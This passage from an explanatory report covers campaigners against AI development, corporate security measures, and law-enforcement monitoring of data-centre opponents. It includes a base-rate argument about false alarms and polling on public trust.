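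Campaigners have reason to reject any suggestion that they share the blame. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Pause AI and Stop AI, two groups that campaign against the current course of AI development, as expressions of genuine public concern, not extremism. It notes that even Anti-Tech Revolution, which wants to dismantle the entire technological system, advocates legal and non-violent means. Jacobin objects to the phrase "anti-tech extremism" because it groups people worried about water, jobs or surveillance with people who commit violence.

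### Security, monitoring and trust

Attacks lead companies and governments to protect themselves, and some forms of protection could make hostility worse. Lubrano recommends better security for executives and researchers, and backup systems so that damage to one site doesn't cut off thousands of homes. Neither measure requires monitoring lawful critics. But guards and fences at company offices might shift the danger to easier targets, such as local officials, whose homes and meetings are seldom well protected.

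Monitoring carries a greater risk to trust. Abrams reports that US law enforcement has begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a potential national security threat. The OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, describes government surveillance of people who express concerns about AI and warns that this surveillance may infringe their rights.

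Broad monitoring would mostly flag harmless people, because violence is rare. Suppose a million people actively oppose data centres and ten of them will become violent. A screening method that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged people would be dangerous. Real screening is unlikely to be that accurate. Abrams therefore wants investigators to look for signs of violent intent, such as specific threats, rather than monitor opinions about AI.

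Public trust is already low. Abrams cites polls in which 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, and 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly. In another, from January 2026, twice as many voters agreed as disagreed that the Trump administration was too close to large technology companies. If a resident learns that the police have a file on her because she spoke against a data centre, she has a new reason to believe that officials and companies are working together. Lubrano warns that treating such critics as a security threat strengthens the story the most radical groups tell about technology and control.
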